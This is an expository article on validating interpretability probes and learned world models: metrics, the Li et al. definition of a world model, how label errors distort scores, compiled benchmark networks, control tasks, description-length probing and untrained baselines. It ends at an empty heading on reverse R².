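# Checking interpretability probes and learned world models against labelled ground truth

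## Probes, learned world models and ground truth

An interpretability probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict a fact about the world from a neural network's internal activity. For instance, a probe might predict a robot's position in a room from the activity of the network that steers it. Researchers compare the probe's predictions with labels, which are the values recorded as correct, and treat a close match as evidence that the network represents the fact in some form. Engineers also train networks to imitate an environment, such as a video game or a physical scene, and check them by comparing their predictions with what the environment does. Both checks depend on the labels matching the ground truth, which is the actual value of the property being predicted.

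A probe's output can closely match the labels for several reasons. The probe may have memorised its examples, or the fact may already have been present in the network's input. The network may even represent the fact but not use it. The value of a check depends on which of these explanations it can rule out.

### The linear probe

A neural network turns an input into an output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using learned weights that stay fixed after training, and passes on a new list. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input.

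Write z for the list of activations at one layer. A linear probe multiplies each number in z by a weight of its own and adds up the results, which gives the weighted sum w·z. For a yes-or-no property the usual choice is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as the probability of "yes". Fitting the probe means choosing w and the constant b to minimise the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). For a quantity, such as a distance, the usual choice is ridge regression. The prediction is ŷ = w·z + b, and the fit minimises

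Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖².

The second term penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength, λ. This penalty matters most when there are thousands of activations and few labelled examples.

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to work from 2015 on word vectors. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied it to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared their probes to thermometers, since a probe measures the network without influencing it. In one of these networks, ResNet-50, probe error on validation images fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they list.

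Later layers make information about the photograph easier for a weighted sum to extract. They cannot add any, because whatever they hold was already in the pixels. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a page of raw computer code for a picture of the same lion. The code holds more information, but only the picture would help someone who needs to run away. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives another example: if every possible sentence had its own serial number, the number would carry as much information about any property of the sentence as a language model's activations do, but it would be far less useful. "Decodable" therefore always means decodable by a stated kind of probe.

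### Scoring a probe

A linear probe with as many weights as examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Alain and Bengio worried about this for Inception v3, an image network whose first few layers have a few million activations each. The standard precaution is to fit the probe on one set of examples and score it on a separate, held-out set.

The usual score for a probe that predicts a quantity is R², the share of the variance that the predictions explain. Suppose a probe predicts how far a robot vacuum cleaner is from the west wall. On four held-out camera frames, the true distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, and the probe predicts 1.4, 1.8, 3.3 and 3.7. The squared errors add up to 0.38. Guessing the mean, 2.5, every time would give a total of 5, so R² is 1 − 0.38/5, or about 0.92. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than the mean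 scores below 0.

R² depends on the spread of the true values in the test set as well as on the errors. If the true distances had been 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 metres, the same errors would have given an R² of −6.6.

For yes-or-no properties, many researchers report AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose the property is "the robot is on the carpet", and the probe gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three frames where it is, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two where it isn't. The probe ranks five of the six positive-negative pairs correctly and gets 0.4 against 0.6 wrong, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Accuracy with a cut-off at 0.5 would be only three out of five. AUROC depends only on the ordering of the scores, so it needs no cut-off. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that negatives tend to score higher than positives.

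### Two things called a world model

Researchers use "world model" to mean two things. One is an implicit world model, a representation of an environment's state that forms inside a network trained only to predict or to act. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) looked for one by giving a language model a few sentences about a chest and a key, then probing whether its activations encoded that the chest was empty. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello.

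The other object is a learned simulator, a network trained explicitly to predict how an environment changes under actions. A simulator for the vacuum cleaner would take the current camera frame and a motor command and produce the next frame. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, note that people extend the term to video generators such as Sora and Veo because their output seems to obey physical laws. They add that producing plausible sequences differs from tracking states internally. A simulator may or may not contain an implicit world model.

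Simulators and implicit world models call for different checks. A simulator outputs its predictions, so anyone with access to the environment can compare them directly with what happens there. An implicit world model has to be found first, and researchers need to decide before they look what would count as finding one.

### A definition of the implicit kind

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", supply such a criterion, and illustrate it with a hypothetical network that controls a robot vacuum cleaner. Their definition has these parts:

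- W, the world: here, the real living room in all its detail.
- X, the observations. A function α, the camera, turns a state of the room into an image.
- Z, the activations at some layer. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into activations, and the remaining part, f₂, turns the activations into motor commands.
- M, the model: the robot's position on a simplified floor plan.
- φ, a function from the room to the floor plan. Somebody with a tape measure could carry it out.
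- g, a simple function from activations to the floor plan. This is the probe.

There are now two routes from a state s of the room to a point on the floor plan. The tape measure gives φ(s). The other route goes through the camera, the first layers and the probe, and gives g(f₁(α(s))). The layer contains a world model if the two agree:

φ(s) = g(f₁(α(s))).

Real networks do this only approximately, and Li and colleagues accept a good approximation. They add that a network with an approximate fit could mix a world model with assorted rules of thumb. The ground-truth label is φ(s).

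As it stands, the definition is too easy to satisfy. For any function g, defining φ as the whole chain g(f₁(α(s))) makes the equation hold for every network. Li and colleagues therefore require φ and g to come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. The common choice for g is linear functions. Choosing a class for φ is harder because nobody can describe a living room mathematically, so they use functions that a person can understand, though they concede that this class is vague.

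A second trivial way to satisfy the equation matters more in practice. If a ceiling camera shows the robot as a single bright dot on a dark floor, a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses gives the robot's coordinates. A linear probe on the activations may well recover the position too, but that would not show that the network had learned a world model. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no function of the same simple kind as g can recover the same information directly from the observations X.

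This condition is hard to meet because raw data often holds more structure than people expect. Even without a neural network, counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear model of gender and of the relation between countries and capitals. Raw observations can also have so many dimensions that some linear function will fit almost any target, so a fair comparison has to keep the two probes similar in power.

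Two further conditions concern the output. A world model is "emergent" if no simple function can read it off the output Y. If the robot vacuum's job were to report its coordinates, we would expect to find them inside it, so they would not count as emergent. A world model is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it. For the robot vacuum, this would mean that its position on the floor plan determines how it moves, and that changing the position encoded in the activations changes the movement to match.

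The definition deliberately leaves out actions and their consequences, as well as performance. A program could predict every board state in noughts and crosses from a lookup table, but Li and colleagues see little point in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

### What a good score is taken to show

Researchers have drawn at least three conclusions of very different strength from high probe scores. The weakest is that the property is decodable. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, define this exactly for linear probes. A feature is decodable if, for a given model, place in the model and distribution of examples, some linear function predicts it with an average loss below a stated tolerance. Changing the model, place, feature or distribution produces a new claim that needs its own evidence. A probe's score on held-out examples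 tests this kind of claim directly.

The claim that a network uses a property is stronger than the claim that a probe can decode it from the network's activations. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates the two. Belinkov explains that a probe's score can't settle whether the network uses the property, because the probe is trained after the network and judged on its own task rather than the network's original one. Li and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the activations fall into two parts and the later layers use only one of them. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network might encode a perfect floor plan in one half of its activations and steer entirely by the other half, turning whenever a dark edge fills the image. The probe would score perfectly, but removing the floor plan wouldn't change how the robot moves.

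Some philosophers define representation partly by use. *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing*, a 2023 paper by Harding, requires that the system use the information in its activations to perform the task at hand. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the concept less general and so loses some explanatory power. They disagree about what the word "representation" should mean, but both sides can agree that decoding information from a system's activations doesn't by itself show whether the system uses it.

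The strongest conclusion is that the network has the property as a category of its own. This is hard to establish because the researcher has to choose the property before fitting a probe, which Belinkov lists as a limitation of the whole framework. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's network represents only two coordinates, and a researcher labels each frame "window side" or "door side" according to the robot's half of the living room. The boundary is a straight line, so a linear probe on the coordinates separates the two sides perfectly. Interventions would seem to confirm the finding, since pushing the activations from one side to the other moves the encoded position and the robot steers accordingly. But the network has no category for sides. A probe would have worked just as well with labels based on any other straight line across the floor, which suggests that the division came from the researcher.

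### What makes a check independent

Whether two good results from different tests are better evidence than one depends on how the tests differ. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that using different materials, assumptions or theories is not enough. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, proposes that the tests' ability to eliminate rival explanations is what counts.

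His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and suspected that the motion was peculiar to that plant. He tried other pollens, and they jiggled too. He then wondered whether the cause was some vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and got the same result. The experiments were nearly identical apart from the powder, but each was worth doing because it could have come out the other way if a particular rival explanation had been true.

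As a working definition, a check is independent relative to a named rival explanation if its result would be different if the rival were true. In Schupbach's scheme, the favoured hypothesis should make a positive result on the new check very likely, and the rival should make a negative result very likely. If the result is positive and his other conditions hold, the favoured hypothesis becomes more probable, although Harris (2025) points out in *Robustness Reexamined* that the increase may be negligible.

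Harris accepts the account for experiments like Brown's but doubts that it extends to agreement among scientific models. A fact about the world cannot by itself explain what happens inside a model; we must also assume that the models are adequate to detect that fact. A probe experiment is closer to Brown's case, because if a layer encodes the position, that alone would explain a good score. Agreement among several learned simulators is closer to the case Harris doubts, since the simulators might share a mistake.

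Under this definition, held-out data can be a check against one rival explanation of a probe's score but not another. Alain and Bengio placed probes in a small network for recognising handwritten digits before it had any training, when its weights were still random. The error on test images fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through these random layers. The test images rule out memorisation, because a probe that had only memorised its training images would have failed on new ones. But a low error on test images doesn't show that the network has learned to represent digits. Here the pixels already contained the answer, and the random layers made it easier to read. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of a network checks whether this explains the score.

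## Where the labels come from and how their errors enter the score

A probe can score higher on a trained network than on an untrained copy and still get that score because of bad labels. In Li and colleagues' definition of a world model, the label is φ(s), which someone could measure directly. Most studies lack such measurements. Their label sources vary in how closely they are tied to the probed model, from a simulator's memory to the model's own answers. The closer the source is to the model, the more easily its labels can contain the same mistakes the probe makes.

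Even accurate labels can't make up for a badly chosen property. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that humans and models often solve the same problem in different ways.

### Simulators and rules

An ordinary simulator, such as a game engine, holds the full state of its environment in memory. If a robot vacuum cleaner drives around a simulated living room, the researcher can save its coordinates with each camera frame. These labels are exact if each one matches the moment of the activations stored with it. If the robot moves at 0.3 metres per second and the log runs one second late, every label is 30 centimetres off along the direction of travel, and nothing in the saved files looks wrong.

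Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, report an error of this kind in their data. They trained probes to identify why a language model's attempt at a mathematics problem had failed, using the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They meant to read the activations near the end of each reasoning step, but the padding used to make texts in a batch the same length shifted the positions. In about half of the attempts, the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. They did not rescore any results with corrected positions.

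For a board game, the researcher can compute the state from the rules instead of reading it from a simulator's memory. A short program replays the moves that Othello-GPT receives and works out what is on every square. This assumes that the program is correct and that the recorded moves determine the state, as they do in Othello. A story about a chest and a key is harder to label. A rule that treats the chest as empty until somebody puts something in it will mislabel any chest that already held something when the story began. The rule makes the same error in every story of this kind, so a probe can learn the error.

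### Databases and annotators

Facts about the real world usually come from a database. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, compared the reasoning that language models write out with the reasoning that probes detect inside them. One of their tasks uses questions such as "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?", for which a dataset records the intermediate answer, Justin Bieber. They trained probes on the corresponding one-step questions, with the first token of the correct answer as the label. (A token is a word or fragment of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.)

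These labels are correct only if the entry was right when it was recorded, is still right, and can be identified by its first token. An entry for someone's spouse, for example, can become outdated. If "Justin" is a single token, the label doesn't distinguish Justin Bieber from any other Justin.

No database records whether a step in a new argument is valid, so researchers ask people. They write instructions, collect judgements and settle disagreements by a rule such as majority vote. The labels can be no better than the definition the annotators share, and for deception, even researchers dispute what the correct label is. Subhnil and colleagues mention that annotators can disagree about which step of a chain of reasoning is wrong. They also point out that an annotator typically looks for the first step that is invalid on its own, but a model can make an invalid step and repair it later. The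 annotator may therefore label that step accurately and still miss the step after which the model can no longer recover.

### Labels supplied by models

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly use another language model as the judge. Hong and colleagues planted misleading hints in multiple-choice questions and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to decide whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. They compared the labelled text with a probe's output, but a judge can also label a probe's training examples.

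A judge applies its instructions, which may not match the property the researcher wants to measure. Hong and colleagues describe the property as explicitly revealing that the model relied on the hint, but their instructions to the judge also count any sign of having seen the hint, even a rejection of it. In one of their examples, five lemons cost $2.00 and the hint suggests a unit price of $0.10. The model works out $0.40 and tells the user that the first thought was incorrect. The judge correctly follows its instructions in counting this as an acknowledgement, but the model didn't rely on the hint. The judge also belongs to the same family as Qwen3-8B, one of the models it assessed, so the two could miss the same things.

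The closest source of labels is the probed model itself. To label whether a hint influenced an answer, Hong and colleagues ran the model on each training question with and without the hint. They labelled the answer "influenced" if the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by more than 0.1. This assumes that the threshold separates influence from noise, although rises of 0.09 and 0.11 get opposite labels. Taking labels from the model can also make agreement between the probe and the labels circular, when the probe is checked against the same behaviour that supplied its training labels.

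Another label of this kind comes from repeated attempts. Subhnil and colleagues took partial solutions from failed attempts, had the model continue from each one several times, and counted how often it reached the correct answer. They called a failure a "capability gap" if the success rate was at most 0.1 at the start and at every later point they checked. Other failed attempts became unrecoverable partway through, and some stayed recoverable to the end.

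With so few continuations, chance can decide the label. If the model would succeed from some point a quarter of the time, eight independent continuations would all fail with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10, and four with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. The researchers had two collections of labels, one made with half as many continuations as the other. Of 815 shared attempts labelled as becoming unrecoverable partway in the collection with fewer continuations, 84 (about one in ten) were labelled as a different type of failure in the other.

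### Labels made by experiment

Some properties concern how a model reaches its answer, which no outside source records. Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that writes out a long multiplication adds up the partial products it has written or recalls the total directly. For 62 × 79, the model writes two partial products, 558 (9 × 62) and 4340 (70 × 62), and their sum, 4898.

The researchers changed one partial product by a random whole number between 1 and 9, up or down, and had the model write the sum again. If 558 becomes 561, a model that adds the partial products should now write 4901, while one that recalls the answer should still write 4898. They then restored the first partial product and did the same with the second. They labelled the original response as following the written working if the new sum exactly matched the changed total in either run, and as recall otherwise.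 They then trained a probe to predict this label from the activations just before the model writes the sum.

A model can give a wrong answer that follows its working, by miscalculating a partial product and then adding faithfully, or a correct answer that doesn't, by recalling the total without adding. On Qwen3-8B, the probe's average score was 0.585 for these wrong answers and 0.340 for these recalled ones. If the probe had detected only correctness, the order would have been reversed. The gap was smaller on Google's Gemma-2-9B, at 0.595 against 0.496.

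The exact-match rule can mislabel arithmetic errors as recall. A model that adds 561 and 4340 and writes 4911 instead of 4901 has used the corrupted number, but the rule counts its answer as recall. This could matter for Meta's Llama 3.1, whose written sums failed to match its own partial products in about 80% of test responses. The test also assumes that the model handles corrupted and intact pages the same way, but a wrong partial product could itself make the model switch methods.

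As a second check, Hong and colleagues used attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between positions in a text, to measure how strongly the model draws on the partial products while writing the sum. This measure agreed with the corruption test on 65% to 78% of responses, depending on the model. Agreement was lowest for Qwen3-8B, where labelling every response as following the working would have done about as well, since the corruption test gives 66% of that model's responses that label. Hong and colleagues also used the corruption labels to choose the attention heads and the cut-off, so errors in the labels could carry over into the check.

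### Networks built to a known design

Researchers can also write the mechanism first and then build a network that implements it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The compiler turns an operation on individual tokens into a layer that processes each position separately, and an operation that gathers information from other positions into an attention head.

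One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", it first marks each token with a variable, is_x, which takes the values 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. To compile a program, Tracr does the following:

1. It draws a graph of the operations and their dependencies.
2. It lists the values each variable could take.
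3. It translates each operation into a block of the network.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, in an order that respects the dependencies.
5. It gives each variable a reserved part of the activations that no other variable shares.
6. It writes out the weights.

The compiled network for this program has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one holds is_x and one holds the fraction.

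Lindner and colleagues suggest using such networks to test probes. In the example, the fraction doesn't exist until the second attention layer, so a linear probe on a single position should do poorly before that layer and perfectly after it. A probe for is_x would succeed from the start, because the input already marks which tokens are "x". Its score therefore wouldn't show where the network computes the variable.

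Researchers can also use a known program to grade an interpretation of the whole network. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover the source code from the compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the originals. They say the simple form of compiled weights made this possible, so it is unclear whether a method that works on Tracr networks will work on trained ones.

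Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) think the difference between Tracr networks and trained ones is serious. In a Tracr network, most weights and activations are zero and no two features overlap, whereas trained networks may pack many features into the same activations. So for *InterpBench* they trained 86 networks to follow known designs, 85 of which were Tracr programs.

The training works by swapping activations. For example, if the input is "xacx" and its is_x values are replaced with those for "aacx" (0, 0, 0, 1), the program's final fraction drops from 1/2 to 1/4. The training penalises the network if the same swap in the corresponding component doesn't change its output in the same way. An earlier version of the method included only this penalty, so components outside the design could still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues also swap activations in those components and penalise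 any change in the output. Their networks passed both kinds of test on every validation input.

These networks let researchers compare automated methods for finding which components carry out a task. One method, ACDC, clearly beat another, subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison using mechanisms worked out by hand found little difference. The networks are less useful for testing probes, because their design fixes which attention head or layer carries a variable but not which direction in the activations encodes it.

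InterpBench weights have a distribution close to that of ordinary trained networks, but the networks are very small and each performs only one task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) says only that they are "claimed to be more realistic". Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such easy cases will also fail on large models. This inference isn't entirely reliable, because their networks had unusually small gradients (measures of how the output responds to tiny changes), possibly as a result of being trained to perfect scores. The small gradients may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. The ground truth is also less certain than in Tracr. Setting components outside the design to zero affected the output, which Gupta and colleagues concede may mean that the designs are "not entirely true", though many researchers consider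 this test unreliable.

### What label errors do to accuracy

Suppose a yes-or-no probe is right on a share a of examples, and a share e of the labels are wrong. Measured accuracy is the share of examples on which the probe and the label agree. They agree when both are right and also, since there are only two answers, when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

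With a = 0.95 and e = 0.10, the measured accuracy is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A perfect probe would score 0.90. A researcher who knows e can recover the true accuracy by computing (0.86 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.95. Independent errors at a rate below one half also do not change how probes rank. For example, a probe with a true accuracy of 0.90 would score 0.82, which is still below 0.86.

Shared errors are worse because they raise the probe's measured accuracy. Suppose annotators call every dark patch of floor "carpet" and so mislabel 10% of frames. A probe that copies them perfectly scores 1.00, but its true accuracy is 0.90. On these labels, it would beat the probe that is right 95% of the time and scores 0.86.

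Let j be the share of examples on which the probe and the label are both wrong. They are both right on a share a − e + j, so in general

measured accuracy = a − e + 2j.

This exceeds the true accuracy when the probe repeats more than half of the labeller's mistakes (j > e/2). Held-out examples don't help if the same annotators labelled them. Relabelling a sample of frames with a tape measure would help, because the copying probe's score on those frames would fall to about 0.90.

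### A measured correction

Subhnil and colleagues report how much label errors changed their results. Their grading program had marked some correct answers as wrong, for instance when the model answered "true" and the answer key had "yes". One of their probes estimates the chance that an answer is correct, and they count a wrong answer as missed if the estimate is 0.5 or more. After they corrected the labels, the miss rate for capability gaps in the 8-billion-weight model fell from 79.7% to 77.9%, the largest change in any result they report. The probe's AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones changed by at most 0.004. The fall in the miss rate is to be expected, since some apparent misses were correct answers that the probe had rated highly.

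The errors mattered more in another comparison. The same researchers trained a classifier on a transformed version of the activations to separate capability gaps from problems on which the attempt became unrecoverable partway. They had decided in advance that the classifier must beat, by 0.05 AUROC, the best baseline that had no access to activations. For the smaller model, its lead fell short at 0.049, but grew to 0.065 when they removed problems with suspect labels. For the larger model, removing them increased the lead from 0.055 to 0.083.

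Both the classifier and the baselines scored lower on the remaining problems, but the baselines' scores fell more. One possible reason is that baselines that read the question had gained by predicting the grading program's errors. The wording of a question could predict those errors, since yes-or-no questions were among those the program misgraded. The researchers could not rule out another explanation, that the removed problems included capability gaps that were easy to recognise from the question.

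## Controls for reading a probe's accuracy

Even with perfect labels, a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret, because the probe also learns from those labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether high accuracy means that the network encodes the property or only that the probe has learned the task. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, whereas Alain and Bengio compared them to thermometers. If the activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task from them, even if the network has computed nothing relevant to that task.

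### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure the probe's own contribution, Hewitt and Liang give it a task on which the network's knowledge is no help. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which means deciding whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb and so on. The activations come from ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the sentences from a standard English collection with 45 possible tags. They build the control task as follows:

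1. List every distinct word in the collection.
2. Give each word one tag at random, drawing each tag as often as it occurs in the real data. "The" might become a verb and "ran" a preposition.
3. Label every occurrence of a word with its random tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a probe of the same kind on the same activations to predict these labels, and score it on held-out sentences.

What ELMo has learned about grammar can't help the probe here. The probe has to identify each word from its activations and memorise the word's tag. It can only guess the tags of words that weren't in its training sentences, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that were, plus some correct guesses on the rest.

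Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which are small neural networks with one or more hidden layers between the activations and the answer. The hidden layers had 1,000 units each, except in the last row:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
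| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular remedy that switches off random parts of the probe during training, did not help. With one hidden layer, selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

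A simpler baseline is to shuffle the labels, so that each occurrence of a word gets its own random tag. A probe can then only guess on held-out sentences, however much it has memorised, because memorising a word helps only if the word keeps the same tag. The shuffled score therefore can't show how much a probe relies on memorising words, but it is still useful for catching mistakes. For example, if a researcher tries hundreds of probe settings and reports the best test score, the best score on shuffled labels may also beat chance.

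Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers, but not that it did so on the real task, where an easier rule may have been available. In Hewitt and Liang's second task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7, while a bilinear probe (a close relative of the linear one) scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. The first probe's extra accuracy might come from memorised words or from information about syntax that the simpler probe can't extract. Hewitt and Liang accept that the second possibility may sometimes make a multilayer probe the right choice.

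### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject Hewitt and Liang's question as a false dichotomy. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating how much information the activations R carry about the label T. The standard measure is mutual information:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R).

Here H(T) is the average uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, but a probe gives an upper limit. Its average loss, −log(probability given to the correct label), satisfies

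loss = H(T|R) + KL,

where KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. A better probe has a smaller KL, so its loss is closer to H(T|R). If the goal is to estimate information, it follows that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. On this view a probe that has learned the task has simply found information that was there.

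The argument also poses a problem for probing itself, because a network's activations never carry more information about the label than its input does. Pimentel and colleagues go further and argue that the activations of BERT, another language model, carry exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. They assume that no two sentences produce the same activations, so someone could in principle reconstruct a sentence from its activations.

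Pimentel and colleagues suggest measuring the gain over a version of the activations with some information deliberately removed, which they call a control function. Theirs keeps the identity of the word but discards its context, as a static word vector does. For part-of-speech tagging, BERT's estimated information exceeded the control's in only five of eleven languages. For labelling grammatical relations, it exceeded the control's in all eleven, but by at most 12%. They conclude that part-of-speech tagging isn't a very informative test, since most words are not very ambiguous.

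Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction with the same equation, which they rearrange as

loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL.

A low loss requires both informative activations and a probe that has learned the task well, because neither H(T) − I(T;R) nor the term for the probe's error can be negative. They argue that either one is enough, which is too strong. A difference between two losses, however, can come from either term. If one layer gives a lower loss than another, it may hold more information about the tags, or it may hold the same information in a form that the probe fits more easily.

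Zhu and Rudzicz also show that control tasks and control functions have nearly the same theoretical error if both use loss instead of accuracy. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two methods was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language, which is thin evidence for their claim that the methods "highly agree" in practice. They consider these correlations high because accuracy and loss versions of the same method agreed no better, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.18. A researcher could easily end up with a different probe depending on the method.

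The better reply to Pimentel and colleagues is that most researchers who use probes want to know how easily the information can be extracted, and total information doesn't measure that. Pimentel and colleagues themselves say their result shows the need to define ease of extraction formally.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, supply a measure of this kind. Suppose that a sender has the activations and labels for n examples, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives probability p(yᵢ|xᵢ) to the correct label yᵢ of example i, the labels cost

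−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) bits.

A confident, accurate probe makes the message short. But the receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total length has to include the bits needed to convey one. Voita and Titov account for these bits in two ways.

In the online code, sender and receiver train identical probes as the labels arrive. With K possible labels, the first t₁ labels cost log₂ K bits each. Both sides train a probe on them, use it to encode the labels up to number t₂, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the last block ends at t_S = n. The total is

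L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples.

Suppose 1,000 labels record whether a robot vacuum cleaner is on carpet in each of 1,000 frames. The first 100 labels take one bit each to encode. If a probe trained on those gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 every time, the next 300 labels take 0.32 bits each. If a probe trained on all 400 gives it 0.95, the last 600 take 0.074 bits each. The total is about 241 bits, compared with 1,000 without a probe. If the first probe for a second network gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.55, but the later one again gives it 0.95, the total rises to about 403 bits. The final probes are equally good, but finding the pattern in the second network's activations took more labels.

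The variational code instead charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)].

The sender and receiver agree in advance on a distribution α over possible weights, and training produces a new distribution, β. The first term is the code length for describing β given α, and it is shorter for weights that need little precision. The second is the expected code length of the labels when the weights are drawn from β. Training minimises the sum, which also prunes units that add more to the first term than they save in the second.

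The two codes gave similar results on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. Description length and accuracy differed most clearly on ELMo's lowest layer, where a word has the same activations in every sentence. This helps a probe on the control task, where a word's label is also the same in every sentence, and a probe with two hidden layers scored higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The online code took 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. When Voita and Titov repeated the test with ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

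The pruned probes help answer the question that selectivity leaves open. At the next layer up, the variational method started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones. A large probe can memorise tags word by word, but here it needed far fewer units for the real tags, as we would expect if the activations already separate words by part of speech.

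A short description still doesn't show that the network learned to arrange its activations this way. The arrangement could come from the input or the network's architecture.

### Untrained networks

Running the same probe on a network with random weights shows how much of the probe's accuracy depends on training. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the lowest layer with random ones and repeated part-of-speech tagging on a larger collection of sentences. Probes on the first layer above the lowest scored 95.7% with random weights and 97.8% with trained ones. The difference in description length was clearer, with 294,000 bits for random weights and 192,000 for trained ones. But the lowest layer alone needed 462,000 bits, so random weights achieved more than half of the reduction that trained weights did.

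Random layers can help because they usually preserve the information in their input and mix it together. Even with random weights, ELMo's higher layers combine each word with the words around it. The activations for "love" in "greed can blind love" therefore carry traces of "blind", which the probe can use to work out that "love" is a noun here. The "untrained" network also had an advantage because Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained lowest layer, so their baseline tests only what the higher layers learned.

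Hewitt and Liang's random network also received trained word vectors, and on part-of-speech tagging with a linear probe it nearly matched ELMo's second layer above those vectors (96.3% against 96.6%). Their selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for the ELMo layer. Probes found it harder to identify individual words from the trained layer, so they probably relied less on memorised words and more on something the layer had learned, which the accuracies alone don't show. Hewitt and Liang also cite Zhang and Bowman (2018), who found a similarly small gap between trained and random networks that became a clear lead for the trained networks when the probe had fewer training examples.

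An untrained baseline can also score too low if the probe's settings suit only the trained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, for example, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) used ridge regression to predict the positions of objects in a picture from the activations of DINOv3, an image network. With the same penalty on large weights for both networks, R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for the random one. The random network's activations varied much less, so its probe needed larger weights, which increased the penalty. Tuning the penalty separately for each network raised R² to 0.66 for the random network and 0.91 for the trained one.

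### Reverse R² and related tests

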